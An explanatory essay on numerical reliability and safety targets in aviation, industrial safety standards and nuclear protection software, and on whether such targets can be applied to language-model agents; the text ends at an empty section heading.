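# Quantitative reliability targets for language-model agents

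## What is a reliability target, and why is it hard to apply to a language-model agent?

A reliability target is a numerical limit on how often a system may fail. Engineers set such limits for aircraft, weapons and the shutdown equipment in chemical plants. The best known is probably the US aviation regulator's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, as given in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). A language-model agent is a language model joined to software that lets it plan, call tools and act over many steps. Companies already use these newer systems to edit code, manage databases and answer customers. A reliability target for an agent is hard even to state precisely, though it seems natural to want one.

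### The basic terms

Course notes from Central Connecticut State University define reliability as the probability that a system runs without failure for a specified time, in a given environment and for a given purpose. A family car might have a 99% chance of getting through a month of commuting without a breakdown. Its chance would be much lower in a desert rally, so "99% reliable" means little without a stated time, environment and purpose.

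Failures can be defined and counted only against a requirement. *Failures and Failure Classification*, a set of lecture slides for engineers by Lundteigen and Rausand, defines a failure as the end of an item's ability to perform a required function. Their example is a shutdown valve that must close within 15 seconds. If it takes 16 seconds, it has failed. If it used to take 8 seconds and now takes 14, it has deteriorated but not yet failed.

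The way to express the number of failures depends on how people use the system. A failure rate is the expected number of failures per unit of exposure, such as an hour of operation or a kilometre of road. A delivery van that breaks down twice in 100,000 kilometres has a failure rate of 0.02 per thousand kilometres. A failure rate is not much use for a smoke alarm, because the alarm does nothing for years and the household only cares whether it sounds in a fire. The right measure is the probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that a protective function does not work when it is needed. An alarm that stays silent in one fire out of a hundred has a probability of failure on demand of 0.01. The alarm's fault may also stay hidden until there is a fire, whereas the van's driver notices a breakdown at once.

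Engineers use two other terms, hazard and severity, to describe how bad a failure could be. The US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), a standard for military equipment, defines a hazard as a real or potential condition that could lead to an accident, and severity as the size of the possible consequences. A wet floor is a hazard that could lead to a bruise or, more severely, a broken hip. The standard's top category, "catastrophic", covers death, permanent total disability, irreversible significant environmental damage or a loss of at least $10 million. Its bottom category, "negligible", covers minor harm and losses under $100,000. Risk combines severity with probability, and the standard rates a catastrophic accident with a probability below about one in a million as "medium" risk, the same as a negligible accident that happens very often. Safety engineers therefore usually set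 limits by severity rather than one limit for all failures.

### Worn valves and coding errors

Failures from wear are much easier to quantify than failures from coding errors. A shutdown valve corrodes a little every year until it sticks. Nobody can predict which valve in a plant will stick next, but an operator with thousands of valves of the same make can count how many stick in a year and expect roughly as many the year after. The industrial safety standard IEC 61508 calls this "random hardware failure". Ladkin (2018) quotes the standard's 2010 wording and shortens it to "your kit breaks" in *Systematic and random error in systems*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers.

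Now suppose the program that controls the valve mishandles the date on 29 February and never sends the command to close. Every copy of the program fails on that day and no other. Replacing the controller or adding a second one does not help if the new one runs the same program. This is a systematic failure. Electropedia's *systematic failure* (2014), an entry in an online engineering vocabulary, describes such a failure as linked "in a deterministic way to a certain cause", which only a change to the design, manufacturing process, procedures or documentation can remove.

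According to the notes that Ladkin quotes, engineers can quantify random hardware failures with reasonable accuracy, but not systematic failures, because they cannot easily predict the events that lead to them. Software does not wear out, so its failures are systematic. Lundteigen and Rausand still leave some room for numerical software targets, because a systematic fault needs a trigger, and if the triggers arrive at random, one can argue that the failures do too. The program then has a failure probability, but it depends on the program's operational profile, meaning the kinds of demand it meets and how often each occurs. If that profile changes, the probability changes too, even if the code stays the same.

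### One run of an agent

*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why agents behave differently from run to run, uses a customer-support agent as its example. In a possible run, a customer writes that an order arrived broken and asks for a refund. The scaffold, which is the software around the model that supplies tools, memory and the loop of actions, combines the message, the refund policy and a list of available tools into one text and sends it to the model. The model outputs a short plan (check the order, check the policy, issue the refund) and a tool call to look up the order. The scaffold runs the lookup, adds the result (delivered nine days ago, price $80) to the text, and sends it back to the model. The model then calls the refund tool, the payment goes out, the model writes a message to the customer, and the loop stops.

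Underneath, the model does one thing over and over: it scores every possible next token, a token being a word or piece of a word. If token *i* has the score *z_i*, the software converts the scores into probabilities with

*p_i* = exp(*z_i*/*T*) / Σ_j exp(*z_j*/*T*)

and then usually draws a token at random according to those probabilities. The temperature *T* controls how much chance enters. Hydari and Iqbal work through a toy case in which the next token decides the agent's next step. At *T* = 1 the agent has a 64% chance of looking up the order, 20% of passing the case to a person, 14% of asking a question and 2% of denying the request. So roughly one run in fifty turns the customer down without having checked anything. At *T* = 2 the chance of an immediate denial rises to 8%, and at *T* = 0.5 it falls to 0.1%. The figures are invented, but the mechanism is how these systems work, and each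 choice feeds into everything the agent does afterwards.

### Identical runs differ

The variation can persist even at temperature zero, where the software always takes the highest-scoring token. Horace He, in Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, sent an openly available model the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at this setting and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses matched for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave the birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City", and the responses diverged further after that.

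The cause is that computers round numbers as they add, so the order of addition can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A server processes requests from many users in batches, and the order in which it adds depends on the size of the batch, which depends on how busy the server is. When two tokens have almost the same score, a difference in the last digit can change which one scores higher. The same request sent twice can therefore get different answers for a reason the user can't control.

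Engineers can fix this with software that always adds numbers in the same order, but it slows the model down. All 1,000 answers were identical with this software, though in a speed test on a smaller model, a job that had taken 26 seconds took 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reported a smaller average slowdown of about 34%. The fix is far from universal, and *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (November 2026) still describes the variation in live services and code-writing tasks.

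Repeatable output also improves reliability less than one might hope. Hydari and Iqbal point out that fixing the random draws cannot stop a web page from changing or a database from timing out. An agent with perfectly repeatable output also repeats its mistakes. By the IEC's definitions, an agent's mistakes are systematic failures unless some hardware has broken, even if random sampling helps trigger them.

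### Nobody lists the tasks in advance

A shutdown valve faces only one kind of demand: to close. An agent takes instructions in ordinary language, and people phrase the same request in many ways. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of "cancel my subscription" and "end my plan", which an agent should treat the same way but might not.

Rabanser and colleagues argue that there is no good description of what a general agent will meet. It may come across any web page, tool or request, so there is no fixed mix of demands over which to average a failure rate. The designers of a collision-avoidance system such as TCAS, which warns pilots of a possible collision, know that it will meet other aircraft at certain speeds and distances. The number of possible inputs is not really the problem, because conventional software also has far too many states to test one by one. Twenty tokens from a vocabulary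 of 50,000 allow about 10⁹⁴ sequences, while a column on software and safety in Communications of the ACM cites an estimate of 10⁴⁰ states for TCAS.

Failure is also hard to define for language-model agents. An agent can reach the right result by an unsafe route, or produce a result that looks fine but breaks an unwritten rule. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) count it as a success when an agent notices that its reasoning lacks support and hands the matter to a person, but a test that only checks whether the task was finished would count this as a failure.

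This argument is strongest for general-purpose agents. A firm whose agent only handles refunds can estimate an operational profile from years of customer messages and judge failures against a written policy. Such an agent is closer to the valve, as long as customers keep asking for the same things.

### The parts keep changing

An engineer who tests a valve can expect it to be the same next year apart from some wear, but an agent can change in other ways. The model's supplier may release a new version, a colleague may edit the prompt (the standing instructions sent to the model with each request), or a tool's provider may change the format of the tool's answers. Pan and colleagues argue that a reliability claim needs a definition of failure, a stated operating envelope (the conditions within which the claim holds) and evidence, and that the evidence applies only to the exact configuration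 that produced it. After a change, someone has to retest whatever it affects.

A system can fail even when none of its parts break. Pan and colleagues describe a maintenance assistant that retrieves an outdated procedure and presents it as current, so a technician follows it. Each part worked roughly as its builders intended. Conventional engineering has a similar problem. The Ariane 4 rocket's guidance software was safe in that rocket, but reusing it in the Ariane 5 led to an explosion and the loss of a satellite.

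### Pass rates

Researchers who test agents usually report a pass rate, the share of test tasks or runs that an agent completes successfully. An agent that always solves the same 60 tasks out of 100 has a pass rate of 60%, and so does an agent with a 60% chance of solving each task.

A stricter measure, pass^k, is the probability that k separate runs of the same task all succeed. With k = 5, the agent that always solves the same 60 tasks still scores 60% on average, while the agent with a 60% chance on every task scores 0.6⁵, or about 8%.

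The gap between 60% and 8% matters a great deal to a firm deciding which tasks to give an agent, because the firm can learn to keep the agent away from tasks it always fails. But both measures count successes, and an agent can score well on them and still cause serious harm.

### A reliable agent can be unsafe

Reliability concerns whether a system does what its specification requires, and safety concerns whether it causes harm. The column in Communications of the ACM gives the example of a gun that is equally reliable in an empty desert and a crowded mall, but safe only in the desert. Similarly, a chemical plant can make its product without interruption while polluting its surroundings.

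An agent can have the same defect. Rabanser and colleagues imagine an airline's agent that skips the identity check whenever a caller volunteers a booking reference. A thief who guessed a reference number could then change someone else's booking. But as long as the callers are honest, every booking change goes through correctly, and the agent could score 100% on pass^k for any k.

A system can also fail often but rarely do harm. A shutdown valve that closes for no reason loses the plant a day's production, but Lundteigen and Rausand class this as a "safe failure" because it doesn't make the plant less safe. Similarly, an agent that hands every doubtful refund to a person would have a poor pass rate but might hardly ever do harm. This only works where stopping is safe. An agent that halts halfway through moving a database may leave things worse than if it had carried on.

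The column goes further and argues that numerical safety estimates deserve no confidence at all. Its author has read hundreds of accident reports over 40 years, and in virtually every case an earlier risk assessment had concluded that the accident would not happen. These reports are a biased sample because they exclude assessments that proved right, so we can't use them to estimate how often assessments fail. They are better evidence of where assessments fail. Assessments tend to leave out accidents in which every component worked as specified but the combination was dangerous, or in which the specification itself was wrong. Both kinds of accident can happen in many ways when an agent has broad access to other systems.

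These difficulties matter because people in several fields now propose outcome standards for AI, which are rules of the form "fail no more than x". Rabanser and colleagues, for instance, suggest that a company could require minimum scores for consistency and safety before an agent moves from a trial to live use. In the military case, the alternative is a rule that a person must take part, however good the machine's record. An outcome standard is appealing if machines come to make fewer mistakes than the people they replace. But it depends entirely on the number, so someone has to be able to define a failure, specify the conditions, and explain how they know the agent stays below the limit.

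## Where do the numbers in aviation and industrial safety come from?

The limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours goes back to Concorde, the supersonic airliner of the 1960s. British regulators started from the accident record when deciding how safe its systems should be. Their reasoning is in an appendix to the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US aviation regulator's guidance to aircraft manufacturers.

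Severe accidents happened about once per million flight hours, and the regulators put roughly a tenth of them down to the aircraft's systems. Systems therefore caused about one severe accident per ten million hours, and the regulators wanted a new aircraft to do no worse:

10⁻⁶ × 0.1 = 10⁻⁷ per flight hour.

A limit for the whole aircraft is awkward to use, because nobody can tell whether the aircraft meets it until someone has analysed every system and added up the results. The regulators got round this by assuming that an aircraft has no more than 100 failure conditions that could be catastrophic, and giving each an equal share:

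10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

The brake team can then work to its own limit without waiting for the rudder team. EASA, the European regulator, gives almost the same derivation in *CS 25.1301 Function and installation* and adds that the figure of 100 was assumed "arbitrarily".

The limit applies to a failure condition, which is a state of the aircraft rather than of a single part. Losing control of the rudder is a failure condition, and the left hydraulic pump stopping is one of the failures that might contribute to it. An aircraft can meet the limit even with a pump that breaks down once in 50,000 hours, as long as something else takes over when the pump stops.

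### Limits by severity

Most failure conditions are much less serious than a crash, and regulators allow them to happen more often. The FAA sorts failure conditions into five classes by severity. For every class but the mildest, it states how often a failure may happen, both in words and as a number.

| Class | Typical effect | Verbal limit | Average probability per flight hour, on the order of |
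|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | None | None |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort | Probable | 10⁻³ or less |
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins, possible injuries | Remote | 10⁻⁵ or less |
| Hazardous | Much smaller safety margins, serious or fatal injuries to a few people other than the flight crew | Extremely remote | 10⁻⁷ or less |
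| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable | 10⁻⁹ or less |

The figure for minor failure conditions is only for reference, and manufacturers don't have to show by calculation that they meet it. The "hazardous" class is new to the American guidance, though the European guidance has had it for decades.

The verbal limits refer to the life of a fleet. A "remote" condition is one that a single aircraft will probably never have, but that may happen several times across a number of aircraft. An "extremely improbable" condition should never happen to any aircraft of that type. If a manufacturer sells 1,000 aircraft and each flies 60,000 hours, the fleet flies 60 million hours in all. A condition at 10⁻⁷ per hour would happen about six times in those hours. A condition at 10⁻⁹ per hour would happen 0.06 times on average, so it would most likely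 never happen before the fleet retired.

But if the aircraft has 100 catastrophic conditions, all exactly at the limit, the fleet would have about six catastrophes on average, even though each condition is extremely improbable.

The limits are also approximate. The FAA accepts a result within a factor of three as "on the order of" 10⁻⁹, because data on component failure rates are seldom precise enough for a finer distinction.

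### No single failure may cause a catastrophe

A manufacturer can't satisfy the FAA with a calculation alone. Designers must assume that any single part may fail on any flight, however unlikely, and show that the failure would not be catastrophic. So the FAA would reject a design in which one bolt holds the tail on, even if the manufacturer could prove that such bolts break only once in a trillion hours. The FAA makes a narrow exception for failures that any experienced engineer would rule out as implausible, but the manufacturer may not use probabilities to argue for it.

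The original Concorde standard set numerical limits for less severe conditions but none for an individual catastrophic condition, because it already required that no single failure could cause one. The limit of 10⁻⁹ came later and covers only catastrophes that need a combination of failures.

The FAA does not accept a manufacturer's calculated probability of 10⁻⁹ for a condition as enough if relevant experience shows that the condition can happen.

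### Safety integrity levels

Chemical plants and factories use a different scheme. Their main standard, IEC 61508, sets limits for safety functions, which engineers add to a process that would be too dangerous without them. Ladkin (2024), in *Difference between software reliability and astrology*, gives the example of a vessel of reacting chemicals. The vessel may burst if the pressure gets too high, so the designers add a valve that releases the contents into a spare tank.

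The standard sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs), with SIL 4 the strictest. It has two sets of limits, which the testing company Intertek (2026) reproduces from the 2010 edition.

| Level | Low demand: average probability of dangerous failure on demand | High or continuous demand: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to below 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to below 10⁻⁸ |
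| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to below 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to below 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to below 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to below 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to below 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to below 10⁻⁵ |

The column depends on how often the safety function is needed. The dividing line is one demand a year, according to Pepperl+Fuchs, a maker of industrial sensors. The pressure valve may go years before its first emergency, so it belongs in the low-demand column. A light beam that stops a metal press whenever a worker's hand crosses it may have to act many times a day. If the beam stops working, a hand will soon be in danger, so the useful figure is its failure rate per hour.

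The two columns roughly agree at one demand a year, where they meet. At that rate, a function with a 0.1 chance of failing on each demand lets through one dangerous event every ten years on average. That is about 10⁻⁵ per hour, the upper limit of SIL 1 in the other column.

A function qualifies for SIL 4 if its rate of dangerous failure is below 10⁻⁸ per hour, or one in 100 million hours. The band's lower edge is 10⁻⁹, which makes it easy to misquote SIL 4 as "one failure in a billion hours". Ladkin finds the lower edges "silly", since nobody would mark a function down for being too reliable, but he expects the next edition of the standard to keep them. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* forecasts that edition for early 2027.

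The lower edge of SIL 4 is also the lowest target that the standard allows for a single safety system. The draft of the new edition, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), explains that the limits of 10⁻⁵ on demand and 10⁻⁹ per hour represent what relatively complex systems can achieve at present, though simpler ones may do better. A company that needs a lower accident rate than one such system can deliver has to add other protection or make the process less dangerous.

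### Choosing a level

For a low-demand function, the required level follows from two numbers. One is *h*, the highest accident frequency that people are willing to tolerate, and the other is *d*, the frequency of demands. Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?* gives the formula:

required probability of failure on demand = *h* / *d*.

Suppose the pressure in the vessel gets dangerously high once every five years, and the company will tolerate one burst in 1,000 years. Then *d* is 0.2 per year, *h* is 0.001 per year, and the valve may fail in at most 0.005 of emergencies, or one in 200, which falls in SIL 2. If better temperature control cut the emergencies to one every 50 years, the valve could fail in one emergency out of 20, and SIL 1 would be enough.

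A plant with a higher SIL is therefore not necessarily safer, because the level may only reflect how dangerous the plant would be without the safety function. A supplier's "SIL 3 valve" can't make a process safe by itself, because the level applies to the complete function, including the sensor that detects the pressure and the controller that opens the valve.

Real assessments have more inputs, and IEC's *Assignment of safety integrity requirements* (2022) includes how often people are in the danger zone and how likely they are to escape harm. If workers are near the vessel only a tenth of the time, and only their injuries matter, the valve can be ten times as likely to fail for the same risk. The IEC also accepts that companies often modify or override this quantitative logic "for good reasons".

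### Sharing out a target with a fault tree

Engineers use a fault tree to work out how reliable each pump or sensor has to be from a target such as 10⁻⁹ or SIL 3. They put the condition they want to avoid, such as the loss of rudder control, at the top and the failures that could lead to it below. If any one of several failures is enough, they add the probabilities. If two failures must happen together, they multiply the probabilities, provided the failures are independent.

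Suppose the limit for losing rudder control is 10⁻⁹ per hour and there are two separate ways to lose it. The designers might give each a limit of 5 × 10⁻¹⁰. If one of the ways requires two hydraulic pumps to stop in the same hour, each pump may fail at a rate of 2.2 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, because the square of that is 5 × 10⁻¹⁰. Nobody could observe the original 10⁻⁹ target directly, but a manufacturer can check a rate of one failure in about 45,000 hours against the service records of existing pumps.

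The calculation assumes that both pumps were working at the start of the hour. If one pump can stop unnoticed, the aircraft may fly for months with no backup. Engineers call this a latent failure, and the FAA's limits on it show that a low total failure probability can be weak evidence of safety.

In one of the FAA's worked examples, seven combinations of failures can cause a catastrophe on a flight of two and a half hours. Their probabilities add up to about 9 × 10⁻¹⁰ per flight hour, just inside the limit, but the design still fails because two of the combinations exceed other FAA limits. One includes a hidden fault that arises at a rate of 4 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, and mechanics check for it only every 1,000 hours. The probability that the fault is present can therefore reach 0.004, and the FAA allows 0.001. Checking every 250 hours would fix that. In the other combination, once a hidden fault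 is present, the last remaining protection fails at a rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, about twice what the FAA allows.

### Common causes and the beta factor

Independence matters even more than hidden faults. Take two identical channels, each of which fails at a rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour, and suppose the system works as long as either of them does. If the failures are independent, both channels fail in the same hour with a probability of

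10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁸.

Now suppose that 5% of a channel's failures come from something that disables the other channel too. It might be a fire, a broken power supply or a mechanic who makes the same mistake twice. This is a common-cause failure, and engineers call the shared fraction the beta factor, *β*. If *λ* is the failure rate of one channel, the probability of losing both within an hour is approximately

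*βλ* + ((1 − *β*)*λ*)² = 0.05 × 10⁻⁴ + (0.95 × 10⁻⁴)² ≈ 5 × 10⁻⁶.

The result is about 500 times worse than with independent channels. As a continuously operating safety function, the independent pair would fall in the SIL 3 band and the real pair in SIL 1.

The usual ways of improving the system don't help much. Making each channel ten times more reliable would make an independent pair a hundred times more reliable, but with a beta factor of 5% the gain is only tenfold. A third identical channel adds almost nothing if the common cause takes out all three. To get within a factor of two of 10⁻⁸, the designers would have to cut the beta factor to 0.01%, so that only one failure in 10,000 affected both channels.

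Beta factors are hard to estimate because well-designed channels rarely fail together, so there may be few shared failures to count. IEC guidance from 2010 offers a method for hardware, and the *PDS Method Handbook* (2010), from the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, has a model for systems with several redundant channels. The 5% above is only an illustration, but shared failures would still dominate at 1%.

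The FAA counts any set of failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent. Because the FAA doesn't allow any single failure to be catastrophic, a manufacturer can't count a second channel as a backup without showing that the two channels are independent.

Showing that two channels are independent takes a lot of work outside the fault tree. Engineers check the aircraft zone by zone for systems close enough to damage each other. They consider outside events such as bird strikes, burst tyres and lightning. They also look for mistakes in specification, manufacture or maintenance that could put the same defect in both channels.

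### What the method takes for granted

All of these calculations start from a list of failure conditions. Engineers write the list early in the design by asking what would happen if each function of the aircraft stopped or worked incorrectly. The FAA relies on experienced judgement to make the list complete, and no formula can ensure that it is. If engineers miss a condition, the analysis includes no limit or fault tree for it.

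The engineers also have to know the exposure, meaning how long and in what circumstances the aircraft is at risk. They know how long a typical flight lasts, and the FAA publishes standard probabilities for some kinds of weather and other conditions. If a failure matters only during landing, they are not allowed to make the risk look smaller by averaging it over hours of cruising.

Sometimes regulators can't describe the exposure, so they don't set a number. The FAA exempts escape slides and emergency lighting from its probability limits because evacuations vary too much for it to have defined suitable scenarios. It asks for particular design features or specific reliability tests instead. This is a precedent for language-model agents, whose circumstances vary far more than those of an escape slide.

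Crew errors are another large exception, because the FAA does not think it feasible to put numbers on them. The manufacturer can generally assume that the crew will respond correctly if the warnings are clear and the workload is reasonable. Yet EASA notes that crew performance and error are significant factors in most accidents involving large airliners, so the limit of 10⁻⁹ covers a fairly small part of what goes wrong in aviation.

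Regulators also treat design errors separately. For complex systems, including software, they rely largely on development assurance, which is confidence based on how a system was specified, built and checked rather than on a measured failure rate.

Finally, the safety analysis holds only for an aircraft built to the approved design and flown and maintained by approved procedures. If somebody modifies the aircraft, the FAA expects at least an assessment of how the change affects the analysis. Sometimes the old analysis still applies, but other changes require the manufacturer to make a new plan for showing that the aircraft is safe.

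### Who decides what is tolerable?

Somebody still has to choose the tolerable accident rate. The Concorde regulators chose the existing rate, which avoided an argument about how many deaths are acceptable but assumed that the past was good enough. IEC 61508 leaves the choice to society, as Ladkin explains, so engineers need another source for the rate. In Britain they can use guidance from the Health and Safety Executive, the workplace safety regulator. English law also requires companies to reduce risk "as low as reasonably practicable", and Ladkin (2008) reports that the regulator uses IEC 61508 to judge whether they have done so. This legal requirement can be stricter than a fixed limit, because a company that meets the limit may still have to make a cheap improvement.

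The numbers are largely conventions, though they look like measurements. The accident rate and the 10% share were rough estimates, and the 100 conditions were a guess. If an airliner has 300 catastrophic conditions, each as likely as the rules allow, its systems will cause three times as many accidents as the regulators intended.

Regulators also apply these numbers to aircraft that don't fit the original assumptions. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, EASA plans to apply the same 10⁻⁹ limit to electric air taxis that carry passengers over congested areas. The division by 100 was meant for a large aircraft. An air taxi with 20 catastrophic conditions would face a total limit five times stricter than an airliner's. The stricter limit may well be right for a vehicle that flies over crowds, but it doesn't follow from the Concorde calculation.

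The FAA replies that the numbers were never meant to be used alone and are not goals for the accident rate. It says engineers should use them only for failures whose frequency they can control with statistical methods. The FAA has kept the Concorde values because aircraft designed with them, together with the no-single-failure rule and engineering judgement, have had an acceptable safety record.

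This is a good defence of the safety measures as a whole, but a weaker one of the number itself. The same aircraft also had backups, inspections and trained crews, so we can't tell from their record whether 10⁻⁸ would have worked just as well. A shared number is still useful because every manufacturer has to meet the same limit and explain which failures it thinks are independent and why. But another industry that adopted 10⁻⁹ without a list of failure conditions to put into a fault tree, or without a way to show independence, would gain very little from it.

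## Do these targets apply to software, and what do the standards say about machine learning?

Engineers can take a failure rate for a flight-control computer's circuit boards from service records, as they do for a hydraulic pump, but they normally give no failure rate to its software. Aviation regulators never extended the 10⁻⁹ limit to code. They rely instead on development assurance, which requires more checks when a software error could do more harm.

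### Development levels for aircraft software

The main standard for aircraft software is DO-178C, which the American standards body RTCA published in 2011. Both the FAA and EASA accept it. A program's level depends on the worst failure condition it could contribute to, and the developer must meet more objectives at higher levels. A typical objective is to show that the code meets its requirements.

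| Level | Worst failure condition | Objectives | Objectives that need an independent check | How much of the code the tests must cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 30 | Every condition, shown to affect the result by itself |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 18 | Every decision, with both outcomes |
| C | Major | 62 | 5 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | 2 | No requirement |
| E | No safety effect | 0 | 0 | No requirement |

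An independent check means that someone other than the author of the work verifies it.

Much of the effort goes into tracing requirements to code. Suppose an aircraft should deploy its thrust reversers, which slow it after landing, only when the wheels are on the ground and the pilot has pulled a lever. Engineers write this as a requirement, break it into more detailed requirements and write code for each. They must be able to trace every requirement to its code and tests, and every piece of code back to a requirement. Code without a requirement is suspect because it may do something nobody asked for.

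The last column of the table concerns structural coverage, which measures how much of the code the tests have exercised. If a programmer types OR where the reverser code needs AND, the program still gives the right answer when both conditions are true and when both are false. Testing those two cases is enough for level B, because the decision has come out both ways. Level A also requires tests in which each condition changes the result by itself, so the testers have to pull the lever while the wheels are off the ground. They find the mistake when the reversers deploy during that test.

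According to DO-178C, developing software to a given level "does not imply the assignment of a failure rate for that software" (quoted in Daniels and Tudor, 2022, *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*). The standard gives no guidance on methods that predict reliability from development data, because the results of the methods then available were not trusted. A level A program has passed the strictest checks, but those checks do not show that it fails less than once in a billion hours.

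Regulators also disagree about how far to trust those checks. At a meeting that one of the two authors attended, EASA said it would not accept development assurance and quality assurance as the only protection against an error that disables all the flight controls. It favours also using software from separate teams. The FAA takes a different view, and in 2022 the two agencies were still trying to reconcile their positions.

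### Recommended techniques in IEC 61508

The industrial standard IEC 61508 sets numerical limits for safety functions, many of which depend on software. But Part 3, which covers software, consists largely of tables of development techniques. For each SIL, the tables list techniques as recommended, highly recommended or not recommended. At SIL 4, for example, the standard highly recommends probabilistic testing, in which engineers run the program on a random sample of realistic inputs. A developer who follows the recommendations for SIL 3 can claim that the software has "systematic capability 3", which makes it suitable for a SIL 3 function.

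One row of the 2010 tables mentions artificial intelligence. There, the standard recommends against using AI for fault correction at SIL 2 and above. This covers only systems that use AI to correct faults while they run, though people sometimes read it as a ban on AI in safety functions.

Ladkin thinks the standard has a gap. The limit on a safety function is a probability, so the software that carries out the function should inherit a probability limit too. But the standard only restricts the choice of software techniques and does not require developers to show that the software meets that limit. Ladkin holds that they have to argue that it does anyway. An annex to Part 7 describes a statistical method for existing software, but only for information.

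Without a stated failure rate for software, engineers can spend money improving the wrong part of a system. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) gives an example from Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. The system fails if a program and a mechanical part both fail, or if a third part fails alone. The mechanical part has a failure rate of 10⁻² and the third part 10⁻⁵. Engineers who need some figure for the software may enter an absurdly low one, such as 10⁻³¹. The program and mechanical part together then contribute only 10⁻³³ to the total, and the third part looks like the only one worth improving. If the software's rate is really 10⁻², the pair contributes 10⁻⁴, ten times as much as the third part.

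Ashmore doesn't ask for much precision. An estimate within a factor of ten would be enough to avoid this kind of mistake.

### Does software have a failure probability?

Engineers have argued for decades about whether these targets apply to software. Daniels and Tudor, who are among the sceptics, would put a program's reliability at either 1 or 0, because it does the same thing whenever it gets the same input in the same state.

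Daniels and Tudor give the example of a program with a counter that can only reach 65,535. The program works correctly 65,535 times, then fails on the next run when the counter returns to zero. Testers who had watched all the successful runs would have been very confident about the next one. Daniels and Tudor also object to adding up hours from many copies. A million copies that run for an hour each give a million hours of experience, but none runs long enough to show a fault that takes two hours to appear.

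Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, accepts that software faults are deterministic but still thinks software has a failure probability, because nobody can predict when one will next be triggered. Users are as uncertain about when a program will next fail as about when a pump will break.

Littlewood reproduces data from a 1984 study of large IBM systems. About a third of the faults were so hard to trigger that each would cause a failure only once in about 5,000 years of operation, while each fault in the most active class caused a failure about every 19 months. Two programs with the same number of faults can therefore have very different failure rates, depending on how easily the faults are triggered, so it makes sense to ask what a program's failure rate is.

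Ladkin (2022) replies to Daniels and Tudor in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*. A Bernoulli process is a series of trials, like coin tosses, in which the chance of success is always the same and no trial affects another. Statistical testing of software usually assumes such a process. The program with the counter breaks this assumption because every run changes the state in which the next run starts. If the testers reset the memory before each run, the runs can form a Bernoulli process and statistical testing can work.

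The two sides also disagree about an example from Daniels and Tudor, a program that can't handle 29 February. If it starts on 1 March 2016, it runs for 35,040 hours before failing on 29 February 2020. Ladkin answers that the date is one of the program's inputs, and that statistical models don't usually justify confidence about an untried input.

Ladkin is right that these examples break the rules of the method, but Daniels and Tudor still have a good point. Engineers can follow the rules only if they know which inputs matter, and it is very difficult to find everything in a program's environment that can affect it. The testers in the leap-year example may not have realised that the date mattered.

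The two sides are closer in practice than they sound, since both would reject a company's claim to have shown a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ by testing. Littlewood thinks failure probabilities are real, but that engineers can justify only modest claims about them before a system has been in use for a long time. One system in his paper still failed about once every 100 hours after its developers had changed the design in response to several hundred failures.

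Identical runs of a language-model agent can differ, so it is hard to maintain that its reliability must be 1 or 0, even for a single fixed request. But the sceptics' practical objections are stronger for agents. An agent that keeps notes between sessions carries information from one run into the next, much like the counter. An agent's environment may also include websites that anyone can edit.

### The protection software at Sizewell B

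The best-known numerical reliability target for safety software comes from Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station that began operating in 1995. Its primary protection system uses computers to shut down the reactor in an emergency. Littlewood reports that the required probability of failure on demand was 10⁻³, or one failure in 1,000 emergencies. This is on the border between SIL 2 and SIL 3, so it was a fairly modest target for a nuclear reactor.

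British regulators want two kinds of evidence for such a system, as Bishop and Povyakalo (2020) explain in *A conservative confidence bound for the probability of failure on demand*. The company must first show "production excellence", which includes meeting the nuclear industry's standards for hardware and software. It must then support this with independent checks on the finished product.

At Sizewell B, one of these checks was a statistical test in which engineers put the final version of the system through 5,000 simulated emergencies. Suppose the true probability of failure had been exactly one in 1,000. The chance of getting through every test without a failure would then have been

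(1 − 0.001)⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.007,

and it would have been lower still for a less reliable system. A clean run of 5,000 is therefore unlikely unless the system meets the target, and it supports the claim of 10⁻³ at the 99% confidence level that the regulator recommends.

The calculation depends on several favourable features of a protection system. Engineers know what kinds of emergency a reactor can have, such as a loss of coolant or a faulty control rod. They can estimate how often each kind happens and simulate them in the right proportions. The system resets after every shutdown, so each test starts from the same state. A correct response is easy to recognise, because every simulated emergency should end in a shutdown. If the system failed a test, the engineers would correct the software and restart the count from zero.

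Testing has to start again after a correction, even after thousands of successes, because those successes came from a different version of the program. Littlewood points out that a correction can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how bad the new fault might be.

Sizewell B shows that safety software can be given a reliability figure, but the figure did not replace development assurance. Littlewood dates the statistical testing to after licensing, so the regulator must have relied on other evidence when it first accepted the software. To copy the method for an agent, a developer would also need a way to recognise a correct run automatically. That is feasible for an agent that issues refunds under fixed rules, but much harder for one that writes legal advice.

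### What development assurance loses with a trained model

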